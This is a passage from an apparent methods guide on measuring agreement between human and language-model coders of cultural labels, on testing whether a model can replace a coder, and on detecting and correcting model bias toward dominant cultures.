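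*D*ₑ is the average distance across all 28 pairs that the coders' eight sets can form. Three pairs combine {Egypt, Sudan} with {Egypt}, at a distance of 0.50. Sixteen combine {Morocco} with one of the other sets, at a distance of 1. The remaining nine pair identical sets, at a distance of 0. So *D*ₑ = (3 × 0.50 + 16)/28 = 0.625, and alpha is 1 − 0.125/0.625 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.74 with MASI, and 0.63 if any difference between sets counts as complete disagreement.

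A paper that reports alpha with MASI should also give the MASI formula, because it varies between sources. Artstein and Poesio's version multiplies two distances instead of two similarities. It gives a distance of 0.17 for {Egypt, Sudan} and {Egypt}, which would raise alpha for these four tweets to 0.93.

### One yes-or-no decision per label

The other common approach treats each combination of item and label as a separate decision about whether the label applies, and counts how often the coders agree. If the scheme has 18 countries, the four tweets involve 72 decisions, and the coders agree on 71 of them (99%). Most of these agreements are on countries that neither coder chose. If the scheme had only Egypt, Sudan and Morocco, the coders would agree on 11 of 12 decisions (92%).

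Kappa reduces this problem but may not remove it. If the researcher pools all the decisions, kappa is 0.82 with three countries and 0.88 with 18. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) instead calculate chance agreement separately for each label and average the results before applying the correction. Their method gives 0.79 in both cases because labels that nobody uses have no effect.

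In their own example, three people label four news sentences with 31 types of bias. Raw agreement is 91%, but the chance-corrected score is 0.23. Leaving out the 20 types that nobody used lowers raw agreement to 76% and Gwet's AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65, while the chance-corrected score stays at 0.23. Four sentences are too few to measure the coders' reliability, but the example shows how a long list of unused labels inflates some measures.

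Coders' agreement that a label is absent can still be informative. Menzner and Leidner give the example of an aircraft inspection, where an unticked box means that a defect is absent. The same is true of a dialect study if the coders actually considered every country. Menzner and Leidner recommend stating whether the coders did so, and advise against removing unused labels after seeing the results.

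Readers can check some published figures, because alpha on yes-or-no decisions can't be much higher than twice the raw agreement minus 1. *Credibility Matters* (Kropiunig, Kremer and Haslhofer, 2026) reports 82% agreement and an alpha of 0.78 between two people who labeled 120 interview segments with 36 themes. If both figures described the same yes-or-no decisions, alpha could be at most about 0.64. One figure may instead describe whole sets of themes, or there may be a mistake.

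*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) applies several measures of agreement to the same task. People and Gemini 3.6 Flash matched phrases in car adverts to features from a list of about 16 and could choose none, one or several.

| Measure | Two people | A person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical sets | 52.5% | 67.2% |
| Kappa on yes-or-no decisions | 0.641 | 0.682 |
| Alpha with MASI | 0.556 | 0.679 |

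About 92% of the yes-or-no decisions were "no", which is why the researchers corrected for chance.

The model's lead over the second person is three times as large on alpha as on kappa. This may be partly because, in 23 of the 118 comparisons between people, one person chose at least one feature and the other chose none. MASI counts this as complete disagreement, whereas the two people still agree on most of the yes-or-no decisions.

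The two columns also cover different samples. The human figures come from 108 tasks and the model's from 1,301. The researchers had also used those 1,301 tasks to improve the model's prompt. They conclude only that the model is as reliable as an additional human annotator.

### Large coding schemes

Reporting agreement at each level is especially useful when a scheme has hundreds of categories. The International Standard Classification of Occupations of 1988 (ISCO-88), for example, has ten major groups at the top and 390 occupations at the bottom. Each occupation has a four-digit code, with one digit for each level.

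*Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a system that first searches the scheme for likely codes and then ranks them. The paper charts the system's accuracy at all four levels alongside agreement between human coding centres on the same job descriptions. Readers can see whether the system falls short on broad groups, where people tend to agree, or only on fine distinctions, where people also disagree.

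The system's first choice was correct in 41.4% of cases, and the correct code was among its top five in 69.4%. The initial search included the correct code among its 30 candidates 87.8% of the time, so most failures happened when the system ranked those candidates. A human coder choosing from the top five would still need a way to search the whole scheme, because about three in ten of those lists would not include the correct code.

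For production managers in manufacturing (code 1222), accuracy depends on how many digits of the code must match. It was 54.6% for the full code, and the most common wrong answers were 1312 (15.9%), 1232 (3.4%) and 1210 (2.3%). If these percentages are shares of all the jobs in that occupation, at least 60% of the answers had the first two digits right, and at least 76% had the first digit right.

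The scheme also makes the most common of these mistakes, confusing codes 1312 and 1222, look worse than it is. Code 1312 is for general managers in manufacturing, who run small firms, while 1222 is for managers of production departments in larger ones. The jobs can be very similar, but their codes differ from the second digit on. A distance based on the tree would therefore place 1222 closer to 1210, the code for directors and chief executives, than to 1312.

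Results by level can still hide big differences between individual codes. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, people and models labelled messages with any of 72 codes about education. For each code, the researchers calculated the Jaccard overlap between people and models, which is the number of messages that both gave the code divided by the number that either did. The overlap was 0.63 for "Grading", which is usually obvious from the wording, but 0.03 for "Professional Development Needs", a code at the same level of the scheme that a coder has to infer.

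## Testing whether a model can replace a human coder

Whether a model can replace a human coder depends on how well another person would have done, which a fixed threshold, such as an alpha of 0.80, doesn't account for. Omar and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash supply one of three labels per item in a range of tasks. For rating photo captions, alpha was 0.85 with the model, which failed their test because panels of three people reached 0.87. For detecting irony, alpha was only 0.19 with the model, but it passed because the people reached 0.20. The irony labels are far less reliable, but hiring another person would probably not have improved them.

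*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared average levels of agreement and found that capable models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. A formal test also sets in advance how much worse the model may be, and checks that the result isn't due to chance in which items were sampled.

### Holding out one coder at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror developed one such test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people who have labelled many of the same items. For cuisine labels, it works as follows:

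1. Hold out one coder, say Ana. For each recipe, find the share of the other coders who match Ana's label and the share who match the model's.
2. Score the recipe 1 if Ana's share is higher, −1 if the model's is higher, and 0 if they tie. The average score, *d*, is Ana's lead over the model.
3. Choose a margin, *ε*, for how large a lead is acceptable given that the model is cheaper. Then calculate *t* = (*d* − *ε*)/(*s*/√*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of recipes. A one-sided t-test turns this into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good for the model if Ana's true lead were equal to the margin.
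4. Repeat with each of the other coders held out, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the same 100 recipes.

| Coder held out | Model closer to the others | Person closer | Tie | p-value, margin 0.15 | p-value, margin 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 12 | 80 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
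| Ben | 14 | 10 | 76 | < 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Chloe | 6 | 18 | 76 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

Ana's lead is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, and *s* is 0.448. With a margin of 0.15, *t* is (0.04 − 0.15)/0.0448 = −2.46, which gives the p-value of 0.008.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction replaces the usual limit of 0.05 with a stricter one for each p-value. With three tests, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.009, the second at most 0.018 and the third at most 0.027. (The limit for the *i*th smallest of *m* p-values is *i*/*m* × 0.05, divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*.) The model beats the coder with the largest p-value that meets its limit, and every coder with a smaller p-value. It beats Ben and Ana with a margin of 0.15 and passes, but it beats only Ben with a margin of 0.10 and fails.

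The margin can therefore decide the result. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model passed when the margin was above 0.30, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. They suggest a margin of 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.10 for crowd workers, and a smaller margin when the coders agree poorly.

These suggestions allow the largest margin when a model is compared with experts, because experts' time costs the most. A large margin makes sense for a rough count of Italian recipes, but less sense for a study of a small community's food, where each mistake does more damage. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that a researcher can justify, including on the basis of how much harm mistakes would do. The researcher should set the margin before seeing the results.

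Ties make the test less reliable when one label dominates. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. A weak model that also gave mostly top scores passed, while stronger models did not. The suggested remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of its category's share, so that every category counts equally. If 60% of the recipes are Italian, 30% Indian and 10% West African, each West African recipe counts six times as much as an Italian one. This weighting makes the results less precise, because 100 weighted recipes provide about as much information as 60 unweighted ones.

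### Swapping in one label per item

Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for large teams, in which different people label different items.

The researcher first draws a bootstrap sample of the items, then picks three human labels at random for each item. These labels form the human panel. The mixed panel is the same, except that the model's label replaces one of the three. The researcher calculates alpha for both panels, subtracts the human alpha from the mixed alpha, and adds the margin. The researcher repeats this procedure a few hundred times, and the model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

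The margin is a share of human disagreement (1 minus alpha). The default is 10%, which Omar and colleagues calibrated for panels of three. If the human coders' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. The margin is 0.01 when human alpha is 0.90 and 0.08 when it is 0.20. With six labels per item, the margins are half as large, because replacing one label in six has about half the effect of replacing one in three.

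A drop of 0.04 in the panel's alpha allows a larger drop in the model's alpha with each person. If the model and the people use the categories at the same rates, the panel's alpha is the average over its three pairs of coders, and only two of these pairs include the model. If the two people have an alpha of 0.60 with each other, a model with an alpha of 0.54 with each of them would be at the limit, since (0.60 + 0.54 + 0.54)/3 = 0.56.

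Whether the model passes also depends on sampling error. Suppose alpha falls from 0.60 to 0.58, which leaves 0.02 of the margin unused. The model just passes if the difference between the panels typically varies by 0.01 from one resample to the next, but fails if it varies by 0.02. In that case, the researcher needs more items to find out whether the model is good enough.

### How often models pass

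Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best prompt after seeing the results.

Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model or the prompt. Every model passed at inferring a restaurant review's star rating, but none passed at judging the severity of hate speech or the persuasiveness of an argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. None of the datasets covers cuisines, dialects or cultural practices, so these pass rates are a poor guide to how well a model would assign cultural labels.

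One dataset, of everyday photographs, had reference labels that could be used to check the test itself. People were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

About 100 items were often enough to test a model. Among models that passed with 300 items, the typical model needed about 110 to pass. In simulations where the model made fewer random errors than the people, it passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. The test needs more items for yes-or-no labels because chance agreement is higher. With these labels, the better model passed 82% of the time with 200 items. This affects many dialect and ethnographic projects, which ask whether a sentence is valid in one country or whether a practice is present.

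A sample of 100 may also contain only one or two items from a rare category, so a model could pass without recognising any of them.

The two tests can give different results. On the nine datasets that suited both, they agreed in 68 of 94 cases. On irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. On the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test. A researcher who ran both could often claim a pass by reporting only the more favourable result, so the plan should also name the test.

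Both tests compare the model with one typical coder. If a project would otherwise use the majority vote of three coders, the model has to meet a higher standard, because a majority vote can be more accurate than any single coder, as it was for Chinese regional cuisines.

### Good enough, or the same as a person

These are non-inferiority tests, which check only whether the model is worse than a person by more than the margin. A model that raises agreement passes easily. An equivalence test also has an upper limit, so a model can fail it if its agreement with people is too high.

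| Test | What the model must do | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test | Match the other coders nearly as well as the held-out coder does, or better | At least three people who label many of the same items |
| AltRA-Test | Replace one label per item without lowering alpha by more than the margin | At least three per item, from anyone |
| Statistical Turing Test | Replace one coder without lowering or raising alpha by more than the margin | Two separate groups of people on the same items |

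He and colleagues proposed the Statistical Turing Test, which replaces each coder in turn with the model and compares the average alpha with that of the all-human group. The margin for this comparison is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two groups of people. They tried the test with GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on judgements of whether political statements were true.

On films, alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed. On political statements, alpha was 0.098 without the model and 0.100 with it, but the model failed, probably because the margin, which averaged 0.034, varied greatly between runs. If two groups of people have the same alpha, the margin is zero and no model can pass. The method also treats each bootstrap resample as a separate observation, so drawing more resamples can lower the p-value without any new labels. A fixed margin and a bootstrap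 interval for the difference would avoid both problems.

A model can fail an equivalence test without being worse than human coders. When Omar and colleagues added an upper limit to AltRA-Test, the pass rate for simulated models that were better than human coders fell from 98% to 3%. Showing equivalence also takes more data. With a slightly wider margin, a model exactly as accurate as the human coders passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

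Non-inferiority is the right standard for most labelling projects, because a model does not need to reproduce a coder's mistakes. Equivalence is better when the study is about variation between people, such as how much Egyptians disagree about which sentences sound Egyptian. A model that always gave the most common answer would remove that variation.

A model can pass a non-inferiority test by being noticeably better than human annotators or slightly worse, so passing does not show that it is interchangeable with them. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, describes a model that passed one such test, the Alternative Annotator Test, as "statistically indistinguishable" from the human annotators. The wording did little harm because the model's labels matched theirs perfectly in that task.

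### What a pass can miss

A model can pass the test by chance when the human coders rarely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues simulated a model that assigned labels at random. It passed in 62–92% of runs when the human alpha was below 0.05, in 6–12% when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in none when alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. They recommend using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2.

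That is a minimum for running the test. The labels may need to be much more reliable to be useful, as with the experts' coding of "generic movement" in rituals, so any report that a model passed should include the agreement among the human coders and identify who they were.

Neither test can detect mistakes that the model and the people share. If every coder calls a Hakka dish Cantonese, a model scores higher for repeating the mistake than for correctly answering "Hakka". In a simulation where only the people had a common bias, the pass rate for models better than the people fell to about 90% in both tests. Worse models passed AltRA-Test 2% of the time and the Alternative Annotator Test 18% of the time. Finding shared mistakes requires an outside record or a blind expert, as in *Agreement Is Not Quality*.

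A model can also pass overall without beating the coders who know the material best. In the example above, the model passes but does not beat Chloe, which matters if she is the only coder from the region under study.

### Testing each group separately

When coders belong to different communities, Omar and colleagues suggest running AltRA-Test separately on each group's labels. They tried this on chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, dividing the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

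These failures were narrow, and some may be due to chance. If the results were independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing in each of 13 groups would pass in all 13 only about a quarter of the time. The Latinx raters also agreed with each other more than raters in any other group, which made their margin slightly smaller. The results are a reason to collect more ratings from those groups before relying on the models.

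A cuisine project could apply the same method to residents and outsiders. Suppose 12 people, three living in Anhui and nine elsewhere, label dishes from Anhui and neighbouring provinces by regional cuisine. Suppose also that all the coders and the model use the categories at similar rates, and that the sample is large enough to ignore sampling error.

| Coders | Human alpha | Alpha with one model label | Lowest alpha allowed | Result |
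|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 | Pass |
| Nine outsiders | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | Pass |
| Three residents | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.78 | Fail |

The model labels dishes much as an outsider would. It would be a poor substitute for a resident, but it passes the test overall because most of the labels come from outsiders. In the simulations, a model that followed a small group's view rarely passed when a larger group supplied most of the labels, even if it made fewer random errors than the human coders did.

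The codebook determines which group's result matters. If the label records how people in Anhui classify their own food, the model has failed, regardless of the pooled result. The model should be compared with the outsiders if the label records how diners elsewhere know the dish. The researcher should also check whether the two groups read the codebook differently before attributing the disagreement to the model.

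Separate tests are expensive because each group needs at least three labels per item on about 100 items. Running a separate test with residents for each of 16 Chinese cuisines would take about 4,800 labels. A project that can afford to test only a few groups should start with the communities whose food the model is most likely to get wrong.

If only one qualified resident is available, the researcher can use the single-expert version of the Alternative Annotator Test. The resident's labels become the reference, and the researcher tests whether the model matches them nearly as well as each outsider does. The outsiders must be competent, because almost any model will do better than people who are guessing. A pass would justify using the model instead of hiring more outsiders, but it would not justify replacing the resident.

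## Finding and correcting errors that favour dominant cultures

A model that can't tell whether a couscous recipe is Moroccan or Tunisian will often choose the better-known cuisine. Suppose 100 recipes could be either, and 70 of them are Moroccan. Answering "Moroccan" every time gets 70 right, while guessing in proportion to the true shares gets about 58 right (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). "Moroccan" is the best guess for each recipe, but always choosing it leaves none of the 30 Tunisian recipes labelled as Tunisian. This undercounts small categories and overcounts large ones, and labelling more recipes doesn't help because the errors all favour the larger category.

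The default label can also be a bad guess, because it tends to favour dominant cultures, meaning those that appear often in the model's training text, and the collection may contain a very different mix. In an archive of Tunisian cookbooks, a model that defaults to "Moroccan" would be wrong most of the time.

### Evidence from labelling, writing and recall

Earlier sections gave some direct evidence that models favour dominant cultures when labelling. Models often label Canadian English as American, and they recognise Sichuan dishes far more often than Anhui ones. Researchers also cite other studies as evidence of this bias, but those studies tested something other than labelling.

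Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, had eight open models write recipes, including one country's version of another country's dish, and checked which country each recipe's title named. The title named the wrong country 25–50% of the time when the prompt didn't name a country, and 15–40% when it did. The wrong titles mostly named South Korea, Morocco, Greece, Thailand, Italy, France, China or the United States. Typically, they named China instead of Taiwan or Japan, Italy or Mexico instead of Spain, and Morocco instead of Tunisia.

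Those eight countries are also the most common in the study's dataset, so they presumably appeared in more of the prompts, which alone could explain some of the clustering. Japan and Spain are also well known. Writing the wrong country when the prompt names the right one is a different mistake from misidentifying the country a recipe comes from, so the error rates don't carry over to labelling. The pairs of confused countries are still worth checking for.

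*CulTrace* looked inside three small open models while they answered questions such as what school cafeterias serve in Ethiopia. The researchers trained a decoder, a language model that turns another model's internal activity into text, and used it at each layer to name the culture that the activity seemed to represent. For Llama 3.1 8B, these were the most frequent wrong cultures for two of the ten countries:

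| Country in the question | Wrong cultures, most frequent first |
|---|---|
| Algeria | Japan, North Africa, France, Morocco, Middle East |
| Azerbaijan | Japan, Russia, Turkey, Kazakhstan, Caucasus |

Japan came first for all ten countries, including the United States. Gemma 3 4B usually defaulted to the United States, so the favoured culture depends on the model. The decoded culture was right 53% of the time for Spain and 7% for Algeria, averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

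The models did not give any of these as labels. Activity that resembles "North Africa" halfway through the model can still lead to the answer "Algeria", and some of the defaults may come from the decoder, which is also a language model. The lists are mainly useful for deciding where to look for errors. For example, someone labelling Algerian texts could start by checking those labelled France or Morocco.

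In an older study, *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2024) built FmLAMA, a dataset of dishes and their ingredients, and tested how well models from BERT to Llama 3 could recall the ingredients. They concluded that the models were strongly biased towards American food. However, when people familiar with each cuisine judged Llama 3's predictions, it scored 70% for American dishes, 72% for British, 69% for Chinese and 45% for Russian. Different people judged each country, so small gaps mean little, but the American score wasn't clearly higher than the British or Chinese ones. Naming the dish's country in the prompt improved recall, but someone labelling cuisines can't do this because the country is what they are trying to find.

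### Whose opinions a model's ratings resemble

People who agree about which culture an item belongs to can still judge it differently. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed 626 generated images of food, clothes and buildings to five American and five Chinese raters. On average, both groups placed the American images towards the American end of a scale and the Chinese images towards the Chinese end. They also answered evaluative questions about each image. Convenience-store food, for instance, may suggest low quality to Americans and fresh meals to Chinese people. Each group was fairly consistent (alpha was 0.86 and 0.74), but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. The researchers had chosen many of the images to divide the groups, so ordinary images would probably divide them less.

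Six models came closer to the Chinese ratings than to the American ones, with average errors of 1.03 and 1.37 points on a five-point scale. Leniency may explain much of this difference, since the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2 and the Chinese raters were more generous on most of the disputed images. Part of the lean towards the Chinese ratings remained when the prompt told the model to answer as an American. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each group separately, which also makes sense for cultural labels when residents and outsiders label differently.

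Most studies of this kind concern subjective ratings of English text. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared how 23 open models and American-style demographic groups rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. When the models were given no instructions about identity, their ratings were most like those of White, college-educated people.

Demographic prompting is meant to reduce such errors by telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group. In the same study, it moved the ratings of instruction-tuned models, the kind that most people use, further from those of Black and Asian people and of women. The effect was largest for offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored texts 0.052 above the average of all raters, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women's scores were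 almost exactly average, yet the equivalent prompt raised the models' scores by 0.039. The prompts seem to have led the models to apply a stereotype of who takes offence.

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) prompted five small open models with every combination of the available attributes, such as age, race and religion. The models' agreement with people was usually highest with one to three attributes and lower with the full set. Part of that pattern comes from the method of comparison, because the researchers plotted the best combination of each size. Eight attributes form 56 combinations of three but only one of eight, so the full set had only one chance to score well. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes.

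Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, studied four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They collected the cases where a model gave a content-moderation rating that no human annotator had chosen, and used the model's uncertainty in those cases to measure how similar it was to each annotator. With three of their four datasets, the models were least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. About 22% of these men were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model, compared with about 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

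The figures barely changed between models or between those three datasets. Lai and colleagues attribute this to biases that the models share from training, but their measure may also not be very sensitive to what a model does. All the annotators came from the fourth dataset. When the models' ratings came from that dataset too, the young African men were the least similar group for only two of the four models.

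Other studies give models questions from international values surveys and use the answers to place each model on a map of countries. The models usually land near the English-speaking West. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated this with 12 models. Two refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all landed in the half of the map associated with self-expression, as earlier studies would predict. Their exact positions were much less certain. A friendly or combative tone in the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. In 42% of model-question pairs, random variation and prompt wording together outweighed the differences between models. The results therefore support a general Western lean, but showing that a particular model resembles a particular country would take far more careful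 measurement.

This evidence gives a reason not to assume that a model told to "answer as a Nigerian" will label items as Nigerian coders would, though it doesn't show how demographic prompting affects cuisine or dialect labels. A researcher who wants to try such a prompt should test it on items that Nigerian coders have labelled.

### Checking a set of labels

The recipe table in the section on single labels gives an example of this error. A person labelled 60 of 100 recipes Italian, 30 Indian and 10 West African, while the model labelled 65 Italian, 30 Indian and 5 West African.

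For each cuisine, dividing recall by precision gives the model's total as a share of the person's. For West African dishes, this is 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5, so the model counted half as many as the person did. For Italian dishes, it is 95% ÷ 88% = 1.08, so the model counted about 8% more. A category that the model uses as a default typically has high recall and lower precision, because the model assigns other categories' items to it along with its own. The ratio for Indian recipes is exactly 1 even though the model missed three of them and labelled three other recipes as Indian, so a correct total doesn't rule out errors that matter to someone using the individual labels.

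The next check is whether errors between two categories run mostly in one direction. The model labelled five of the ten West African recipes Italian but only one of the 60 Italian recipes West African, a net gain of four for Italian. Comparing every pair of categories this way shows which ones gain recipes from which others, as when the model labels Tunisian recipes Moroccan.

These errors still don't prove that the model is especially biased towards Italian. Of the six West African recipes it missed, it labelled five Italian and one Indian. If it had assigned them at random in proportion to the person's totals for those two cuisines, four would have gone to Italian on average, and five or more about a third of the time. The table shows that the model mislabelled West African recipes as other cuisines, but a larger sample of them is needed to test whether it chooses Italian more often than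 Italian's share would predict.

In a swap test, the researcher looks for the cause of an error by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the label, such as the cook's name or the language of the instructions, and having the model label the item again. If the codebook defines cuisine by cooking tradition, jollof rice should be labelled West African whether the cook is called Ngozi or Giulia. But if the codebook treats the cook's community as evidence, the name is relevant and the researcher needs to change a different detail.

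Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, tested three models, including GPT-4o, on pictures of food, festivals and clothing from five countries. They used an image generator to replace the person in each picture with someone of a different ethnicity, then asked the models which country the food, festival or clothing came from. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average. The drop was nearly always less than 15 points for British and American pictures, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 40 points for some sets of pictures from Azerbaijan.

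Editing can damage a picture, so part of any fall in accuracy may have nothing to do with ethnicity. As a rough control, the study includes edited pictures in which the new person resembled the country's usual population, and accuracy on these fell by only two points. A text project needs the same control. Suppose replacing Nigerian names with Italian ones changes 12 of 100 labels, and replacing them with other Nigerian names changes 8. Only about four of the changes then seem to come from the switch of culture. The researcher should also check whether those labels moved towards Italian.

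Researchers can run a similar test by changing the language. A fluent speaker translates a sample of recipes, leaving the dish names as they are, and the researcher compares the model's labels before and after translation. This test works for cuisine labels but not for dialect labels, because translation removes the dialect.

Members of the affected group should also review a sample of items. A West African reviewer who checked only the five recipes that the model labelled West African would find one mistake and none of the six omissions, five of which are among the 65 recipes labelled Italian. Reviewers therefore need a random sample from the other categories, with extra items from those that seem to be gaining items. They should label the sample before seeing the model's answers. They may also spot problems with the scheme, such as a single category for several distinct dishes. If there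 are enough reviewers, the group-wise replacement tests in the previous section can use the same labels.

### Correcting a category's share

Researchers often want to know how common a category is in a whole collection, and they can correct their estimate without correcting every label. Suppose the 100 recipes are a random sample from a large collection, and the model labels 5% of both the sample and the full collection West African.

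1. For each sampled recipe, score the person's label 1 if it is West African and 0 if not. Do the same for the model's label, then subtract the model's score from the person's. The result is +1 for the six recipes the model missed, −1 for the one it wrongly included, and 0 for the other 93.
2. The average difference is (6 − 1)/100, or 5 points.
3. Adding this to the model's 5% gives a corrected share of 10%.

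The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another, is √((0.07 − 0.05²)/100), or 2.6 points, where 0.07 is the share of recipes on which the person and the model disagreed. The person's labels alone would also give an estimate of 10%, with a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90/100), or 3.0 points. Adding the model's labels for the entire collection therefore narrows the 95% interval only from 4–16% to 5–15%.

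The other cuisines gain more. The table assumes that the model's shares in the full collection match those in the sample. The last column shows how many recipes a person would have to label to get the same precision without the model.

| Cuisine | Model's share | Corrected share | Standard error, person alone | Standard error, corrected | Equivalent human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 65% | 60% | 4.9 | 3.3 | 223 |
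| Indian | 30% | 30% | 4.6 | 2.4 | 350 |
| West African | 5% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 133 |

With human labels alone, the uncertainty about a rare category comes mostly from how many of its items happen to be in the sample. After the correction, it comes from how many disagreements between the model and human labels the sample contains. Here there are ten items and seven disagreements, so using the model reduces the uncertainty only a little. The reduction is large for Indian recipes, which have six disagreements among 30 recipes.

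For very rare categories, mistakes can outnumber the real items, as they did for rare languages. The corrected estimate will then usually be less precise than one from the human sample alone. Having people label more of the recipes likely to be West African can improve precision, as long as the calculation uses the sampling weights described earlier.

The correction can be uncertain too. If the model were equally likely to miss West African recipes and to add false ones, a split at least as uneven as six to one would still happen about one time in eight. The 5% and the 10% are therefore not clearly different on this evidence, though the corrected figure is still the better estimate. The correction also doesn't identify the missing recipes, so someone compiling a West African cookbook from the collection would still have only the ones the model found.

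### Corrections for other kinds of analysis

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a general method based on this idea. The researcher calculates a result from the model's labels, then uses a human-labelled sample to estimate how far off it is. *Design-based supervised learning* (DSL) builds the correction into the value for each item, which makes it convenient for regressions. In its simplest form, an item outside the sample keeps the model's label, and a sampled item gets

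adjusted value = model's label + (person's label − model's label)/*π*

where *π* is the item's probability of being sampled. If the sample is 100 recipes from 10,000, *π* is 0.01. A West African recipe that the model missed gets a value of 0 + 1/0.01 = 100, and a recipe that it wrongly included gets 1 − 1/0.01 = −99. These values make no sense for individual recipes, but each sampled recipe stands in for about 100 in the collection. The model labelled 500 recipes West African, and the adjustments add 600 for the six it missed and subtract 100 for the false one. The total is 1,000, or 10% of the collection, as before.

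Both methods need a random sample with known selection probabilities. If a reviewer checks only the labels that look odd, the sample can't be used to estimate how often the model is wrong overall. Both also treat the human labels as correct. If the coders don't know West African food and also label it Italian, the corrected share of West African food will still be too low.

Comparisons between groups need particular care because a model may miss more items in one group than in another. Suppose 10% of the recipes in each of two magazines are West African, but one magazine prints dish names in local languages and the other translates them into English. With one prompt, the model finds 40% of the West African recipes in the first magazine and 80% in the second, and it labels no other recipes as West African. The magazines then appear to be 4% and 8% West African. With 20,000 recipes in each,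 this difference would be highly statistically significant. With another prompt, the model finds 70% in both, so both magazines appear to be 7% West African.

Researchers call this risk *LLM hacking*, by analogy with p-hacking, where someone tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. It can happen without any intent to mislead, because a researcher who tries just one reasonable prompt could easily pick one that leads to a wrong conclusion. Choosing the model and prompt before seeing the results keeps researchers from picking the conclusion they prefer, but it doesn't remove the bias. Running several reasonable combinations of model and prompt shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice, although they may all share the same error.

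Human labels for a sample of recipes from each magazine can correct the bias. With 400 labelled recipes per magazine, the corrected difference would be zero on average, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. A single correction for the combined collection would leave the false difference unchanged, because it would add the average shortfall of four points to both magazines, giving 8% and 12%.

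### Items with more than one defensible label

These corrections assume that every item has a right answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range if some dishes could still reasonably go in two cuisines after the codebook has been revised (see the section on codebooks).

Nobody can review a whole collection for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate it from disagreement between models, then correct the estimate the same way they correct a category's share. Suppose several models disagree on 6% of the recipes, both in the full collection and in a random sample, but reviewers judge only 4% of the sample to be truly ambiguous. The correction is −2 points, so the estimated ambiguous share is 4%, which is also the width of the range. The researchers advise reviewers to count an item as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another defensible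 label. This may make the range wider than necessary, but missing ambiguous items could leave the right answer outside it.

They tried the method on 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches. They wanted to know whether permanent members of the Security Council, or small island states, were more likely than other countries to present climate change as a security threat. The three researchers reviewed 200 random passages and judged 24 ambiguous. One of these called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" without mentioning security or the Security Council.

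For a regression, the lower end of the range is the estimate when each ambiguous passage gets whichever label reduces the effect, and the upper end is the estimate when each gets whichever label increases it. These ranges were much wider than the intervals from the uncorrected model labels or from DSL, and choosing different defensible labels could reverse the sign of an effect. This is a worst case, since it assumes that all the ambiguous passages push the result in the same direction. The narrower DSL interval is appropriate if the human coders' majority vote is an acceptable definition of the right label.

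## Reporting model-assisted labelling

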